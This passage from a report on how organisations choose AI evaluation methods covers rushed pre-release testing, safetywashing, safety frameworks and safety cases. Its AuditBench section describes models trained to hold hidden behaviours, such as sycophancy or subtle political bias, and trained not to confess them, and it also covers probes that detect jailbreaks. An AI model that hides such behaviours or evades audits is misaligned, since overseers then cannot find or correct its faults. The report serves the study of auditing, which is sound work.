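of them. At four days, that is about 37%. Real testers would find the obvious problems first, which would make a short test look better than this, and automation could help further. But problems that take weeks to uncover would probably still be missing from the results.

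These cases come close to meeting the conditions for an override. The developers could have delayed the release to allow more testing, and they presumably knew that evaluators wanted more time. For GPT-4o, employees' accounts link the short test directly to the launch date. For Astra, the motive is inferred, since NPR does not report why OpenAI set that timetable. A developer could also argue that extra days of testing would have found too little to justify the delay, and outsiders cannot check this without knowing what a longer test would have found.

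Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers can almost dictate terms because they "have all the bargaining power". *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, similarly says that developers that grant access to non-public information can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An evaluator that objects may not get access to the next model.

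An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those developers. Under an arrangement between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, announced in September 2026, Accenture's evaluators will have access much like that of employees, which should help them find problems. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship. Neither company addressed this potential conflict of interest in its press release.

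Later that month, President Trump met AI executives and unveiled the document in which six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to work with outside evaluators and to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour. The document signalled that the government would not regulate the companies for now.

The pledge could make outside evaluation more common, but it is voluntary. As NPR describes the pledge, a company could keep it while giving evaluators as little time as SecureBio had. Kokotajlo wants a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. Even then, developers would need to act on the findings, and the Belfer Center found few public signs that they do.

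For a deployer, the length and terms of an outside evaluation matter as much as the evaluator's name. If the hospital's vendor says that independent experts tested the underlying model, the hospital can ask how many days they had, what they left out, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing, a term that resembles "greenwashing", means presenting something as progress on safety when it does little to make a system safer. Critics of hiring audits use a similar word. According to NYU Tandon's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools*, Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, warned that weak audits could lead to "fairwashing", in which a tool little better than a random choice gets a stamp of approval. Her warning is an expert's prediction rather than a finding.

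Gerchick and colleagues later found claims of this kind. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit left out how many applicants were in each group and whether anyone's data was missing. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool, though such audits might have gone unpublished. These claims went well beyond the evidence, but the researchers could not tell whether the companies knew this.

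The best-known study of safetywashing in AI research, *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024), compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. On several of the safety benchmarks, more capable models scored higher almost automatically, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. The study does not show how often developers do this or whether they do it deliberately.

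The evidence that commercial interests distort developers' research priorities is weaker. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five AI companies and six US universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects in deployed systems, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives. But the universities' figure was only 6%, and universities don't have the same products to protect. The researchers also discuss a lack of data on deployed systems, which could explain much of the neglect at universities. Companies may also study these subjects without publishing the results.

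Williams and Scurrell go further, arguing that developers design internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, not to find as many failures as possible. In their position paper, they cite incidents and compare AI with aviation and medicine, but they do not measure how developers decide what to test. Their claim is plausible and fits what employees said about GPT-4o, but one company's rushed test is weak evidence about a whole industry.

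### When an interest is a fair reason

Elected governments are entitled to set priorities. A government that wants its testers to concentrate on biological weapons instead of discrimination has made a political choice, which voters can judge only if they know what the government chose and what it found. That is a good argument against keeping frameworks and results secret. Setting priorities is different from deciding whether a test works, so a minister's decision that political slant matters doesn't make a bad test of it valid.

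A weaker method may do more good than a better one that people refuse to use. For example, a test that a hospital's vendor accepts can lead to more repairs. Stoyanovich thought that New York's law had loopholes but was "much better than not having a law" (NYU Tandon, *New York City moves to regulate how AI is used in hiring*). She added that nobody learns how to regulate without trying. Some auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said that the law had led clients to look at their use of AI more broadly.

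This defence holds only if the concession wins acceptance. New York's law had a narrow scope and an undemanding metric but still produced few public audits, though nobody knows how many employers it covered. A stricter law might have done better, or it might have led employers to stop using the tools in the city, as one did.

An argument can be right even when the person making it has an interest in the outcome. The Partnership for New York City wanted to spare its members an audit, and it complained that employers lacked data on race. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 83% of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants. The Partnership had identified a real weakness in the method, but it proposed abolishing the audit, while Gerchick and colleagues want to improve it.

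## What helps an organisation choose better?

Habit and commercial convenience influence the choice of method more when nobody has measured how well the alternatives work. An organisation can measure this by planting known faults and counting how many each method finds. Most of the other remedies make these results harder to ignore.

### Comparing methods on planted faults

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for auditing AI models by testing how well they find behaviours planted in the models. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess,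 using one of two methods, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

An AI agent investigated each model without knowing what the researchers had planted. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. It ended by making ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on each model.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone, and 51.6% to 58.0% of the time with the three best tools, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. The same prompting techniques without the second model's help did no better than chat, partly because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of these techniques, the agent never tried it. A hospital should therefore test methods with the staff who will use them, because a supplier's expert may get far more out of a tool in a demonstration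 than those staff would.

Some tools made the agent perform worse. One altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions, which led the agent to investigate faults the models did not have.

The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat chat by more than about two percentage points. If the hospital planted only one kind of fault, such as allergies deleted from otherwise good summaries, it could choose a method that finds little else.

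Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own. Their scoring also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so an agent that is right once and wrong nine times gets full marks. A hospital would have to investigate all ten suspicions, so its own test should include sound summaries as well as faulty ones and count false alarms.

### Methods that find different faults

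One tool in the AuditBench study gave the agent transcripts from Petri, a program that automatically holds test conversations with a model. The agent's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but it detected one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 of 64 with chat alone. An organisation that looked only at overall success rates would reject a tool that more than doubled the chance of detecting that behaviour.

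The same thing can happen when a hospital combines methods. In an invented example, the vendor supplies a test copy of the summariser with 50 known faults, and the hospital tries three methods on it:

| Methods | Faults found (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 12 |
| Clinicians' review | 30 |
| Red-teaming | 20 |
| Benchmark and clinicians' review | 33 |
| Clinicians' review and red-teaming | 43 |

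The number of faults that two methods have in common is

found by the first + found by the second − found by the pair

The benchmark and the clinicians' review find nine of the same faults (12 + 30 − 33), so the benchmark adds only three to the review's 30. Red-teaming and the review find seven of the same faults, so red-teaming adds 13. If red-teaming and the review missed faults independently, the hospital would expect them to find about 38 in total. They find 43 because each tends to catch what the other misses.

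Red-teaming also scores higher than the benchmark when each is used alone, so the hospital might have picked the right pair without looking at the overlap. But if the clinicians had also found 18 of the 20 faults that red-teaming found, clinicians and red-teaming together would have found 32 faults, and the benchmark would have been the better partner despite its lower score.

Fifty faults are enough to tell these two pairs apart. If the benchmark and red-teaming were equally good at adding to the review, chance would produce a gap as large as 3 against 13 no more than about 2% of the time. A gap of 5 against 8 would be very little evidence that either was better. The count also ignores how serious each fault is. If the benchmark's three extra faults were missing allergies and red-teaming's 13 were wrong appointment dates, the hospital should prefer the benchmark.

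### Dropping a method that does not help

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading a model's internal activity. It rewrites the numbers inside the model as a combination of a few active "features", in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept people understand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on these tools. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported a test of whether the tools were useful.

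The researchers chose a practical task: spotting harmful requests, even when a jailbreak disguised them. They compared detectors built from autoencoder features with linear probes, which take little compute and score a model's activations against a single direction. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on almost as many new ones from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks. They had expected the autoencoder detectors to do well on the new prompts, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to be misled by accidental patterns in the training data.

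The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse than the probes on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This result alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change direction, but other studies were also disappointing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how apparent gains kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong simple alternative. These results were not fully independent, since Kantamneni's co-authors included two members of the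 Google DeepMind team.

The team gave autoencoders lower priority but kept them for jobs such as finding flaws in a dataset. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reviews the decision. The team had measured progress largely by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity with few features. It thinks it would have learned much faster from practical tasks. It now tries the simplest method first and adds complexity only when that fails.

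Later evidence mostly supports the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. In the AuditBench study, autoencoders added little overall. For one group of models, they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but three other tools reached 14 or 15.

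Researchers still disagree, however. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but argue that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a paper whose title states that autoencoders can beat simple methods at steering a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues list the task-based approach as only one of six orientations in interpretability research.

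This is a single case, reported by the people who made the decision, and they were choosing a research topic rather than a safeguard for patients. But they dropped a method they had invested in heavily after comparing it with a simpler alternative on a task that mattered. Before the hospital pays for a sophisticated monitor, it could likewise run the monitor and its own simple allergy check on the same planted faults.

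### Deciding in advance what each result will trigger

A comparison is useful only if its result could change what the organisation does, and many product teams have no plan for a bad result. Developers of the most advanced models have tried to solve this problem with frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on what the company will do if, for example, a model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon.

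*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that matched the top score on each criterion would get 54% overall.

Most frameworks explain how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, and 10 of the 12 scored at least 50% on that criterion. But few commit the company to a particular decision. Eight scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk, and none scored more than 10% on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Four scored 50% on having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards are inadequate, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

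The grades cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. They also involve judgement. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. But most of the companies show the same contrast between clear procedures and vague triggers, so it probably does not depend on a few generous or harsh marks.

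Companies can also weaken their commitments. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to external testing of its safeguards, but the August version dropped that commitment. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a company making such a change has learned something or is backing away from its commitment unless the company explains the change.

Anthropic explained a large change to its 2023 policy, under which it had promised stricter safeguards if a model passed certain levels of ability. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build the classifiers that block content about dangerous weapons. But models often came close to a threshold without clearly passing it. In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory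 trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and replaced much of the old scheme with public goals and regular risk reports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's lead author writes that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". The company also cited slow government action and safeguards that no company could provide alone. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic loosened its rule just as it was about to become expensive. The published reasons don't settle this, but critics can examine them.

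The hospital has an easier task, because it can count missing allergies. It still needs to decide what to do about a middling result. Suppose it tests the summariser on 300 records that contain allergies and writes down this rule beforehand:

| Summaries with a missing allergy | Decision | Chance if the tool omits 0.5% of allergies | Chance if it omits 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release, with the automatic allergy check | 22% | Under 0.1% |
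| 1 to 3 | Release only for patients whose allergies a doctor has just confirmed, and test again after repairs | 71% | 2% |
| 4 or more | Do not release | 7% | 98% |

(For simplicity, each record contains one allergy.) The rule would almost always stop the worse tool, but it would usually put the better one in the middle row. The committee should therefore adopt the rule only if it would accept a restricted release. Otherwise, it should plan a larger test from the start.

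### Safety cases

A decision rule usually covers one test, while a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a whole system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Industries such as aerospace and carmaking also use them.

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The hospital's main claim might be that the summariser is acceptably safe for doctors to use before outpatient appointments. This could rest on three smaller claims: the tool rarely omits a recorded allergy, the automatic check catches most omissions, and doctors open the full record when the summary contains no allergy information.

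For the first claim, the evidence would be the test on 300 records. In its argument, the hospital would have to explain why those records resemble future ones and what happens when the vendor changes the model. The hospital may find that it has no evidence for the third claim, and so learn what to measure next. It may also find that a benchmark score it was about to pay for supports none of the claims.

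Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers and developers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. A typical safety case for an advanced model is written after development and argues that tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, by contrast, engineers make an engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example of an AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

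They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start of development. But a company facing a launch date may not use the method as its designers intended. A person whose job is to argue that a product is safe has an incentive to overlook evidence that it isn't.

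Some AI researchers have suggested reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The hospital could get some of the same benefit by asking a doctor who had no part in the purchase to look for flaws in the safety case.

Decades of use show that industries find safety cases workable, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents. Although a deployer can't control the model's training, it can influence how people use the product, for example by putting the allergy list at the top of the screen. It should include such decisions in its safety case.

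### Regular and independent review

A method that worked last year may stop working when the records, the staff or the model changes. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to reassess regularly whether their metrics are still appropriate and their controls still effective, using reports of errors and of harm to the people affected (Measure 1.2). It also asks them to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system (Measure 1.3), and to gather feedback on how well the measurement is working (Measure 4).

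For the hospital, this could mean meeting every three months to review each missing allergy discovered and ask which check should have caught it. If three of the last four came from scanned letters and the test set contains hardly any scanned letters, it needs more of them. NIST leaves the frequency and much of the detail to the organisation, so a hospital could also hold and record the meeting without changing anything.

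An outside reviewer might help. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines reviews of whether a developer follows its own framework. It cites research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to management.

Reviews require fees and managers' time. Some of the cost is the same however small the review, so Homewood and colleagues think smaller AI companies may not be able to afford one. Outside reviewers can also leak sensitive information. One study found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though this count was not limited to reviewers. A mistaken review could also create a false sense of security.

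In the cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads the company's policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't hold any decisions until it has the findings. This is very close to box-ticking. In the most thorough review, experts also examine internal records and technical systems every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

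Even a thorough compliance review does not assess whether the rules are any good. Homewood and colleagues call that assessment a review of adequacy. A compliance review could confirm that doctors signed every summary, but not that their checks caught any errors.

Anthropic's record of its own lapses contains a similar mixture. Anthropic (2026) reports that in October 2024 it disclosed finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The delay broke a rule but probably mattered little, whereas the missing techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

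It also helps if the reviewer is free to report what they find. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies, and all of them scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A hospital that pays for a review can write that promise into the contract and let the reviewer report directly to the board.

Published research on AI safety gets little independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim. The sample was small, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person assessed the papers. Still, a deployer's own trial of a method may well be the first by anyone outside the team that invented it.

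### Choosing with little money

A small clinic cannot afford all of this, so it should begin with the remedies that cost least and have the clearest evidence. Planting faults shows directly which method finds more of them. The evidence that the other remedies lead organisations to choose better methods is indirect. For advance rules, it is mainly one company's account of its own policy; for safety cases, it is mainly their long use in other industries; and for compliance reviews, it is mainly studies of auditing elsewhere. A stronger test would give a remedy, such as a written decision rule, to some hospitals but not to other similar ones, and compare how many in each group went on to release a faulty tool.

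Lack of direct evidence is a good reason to limit spending on a remedy, but a one-page decision rule takes about an hour to write. The clinic could write the rule first and then run 40 records with allergies through the summariser. A doctor could check the allergies in 80 minutes, at two minutes per summary. The practice manager could also test whether a second doctor notices missing allergies, using 20 summaries with allergies deleted, mixed with correct ones. For an independent view, the clinic could swap reviewers with a neighbouring practice.

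If the tool omits no allergies in 40 records, its true omission rate could still be as high as about 7%, which is too high to rely on the tool without another check. But eight clinics that use the same tool could each test 40 records and pool their counts without sharing any patient's record. If they found no omissions in the 320 records, the upper limit would fall to about 1%, provided the clinics have similar records and the vendor has given them all the same version.
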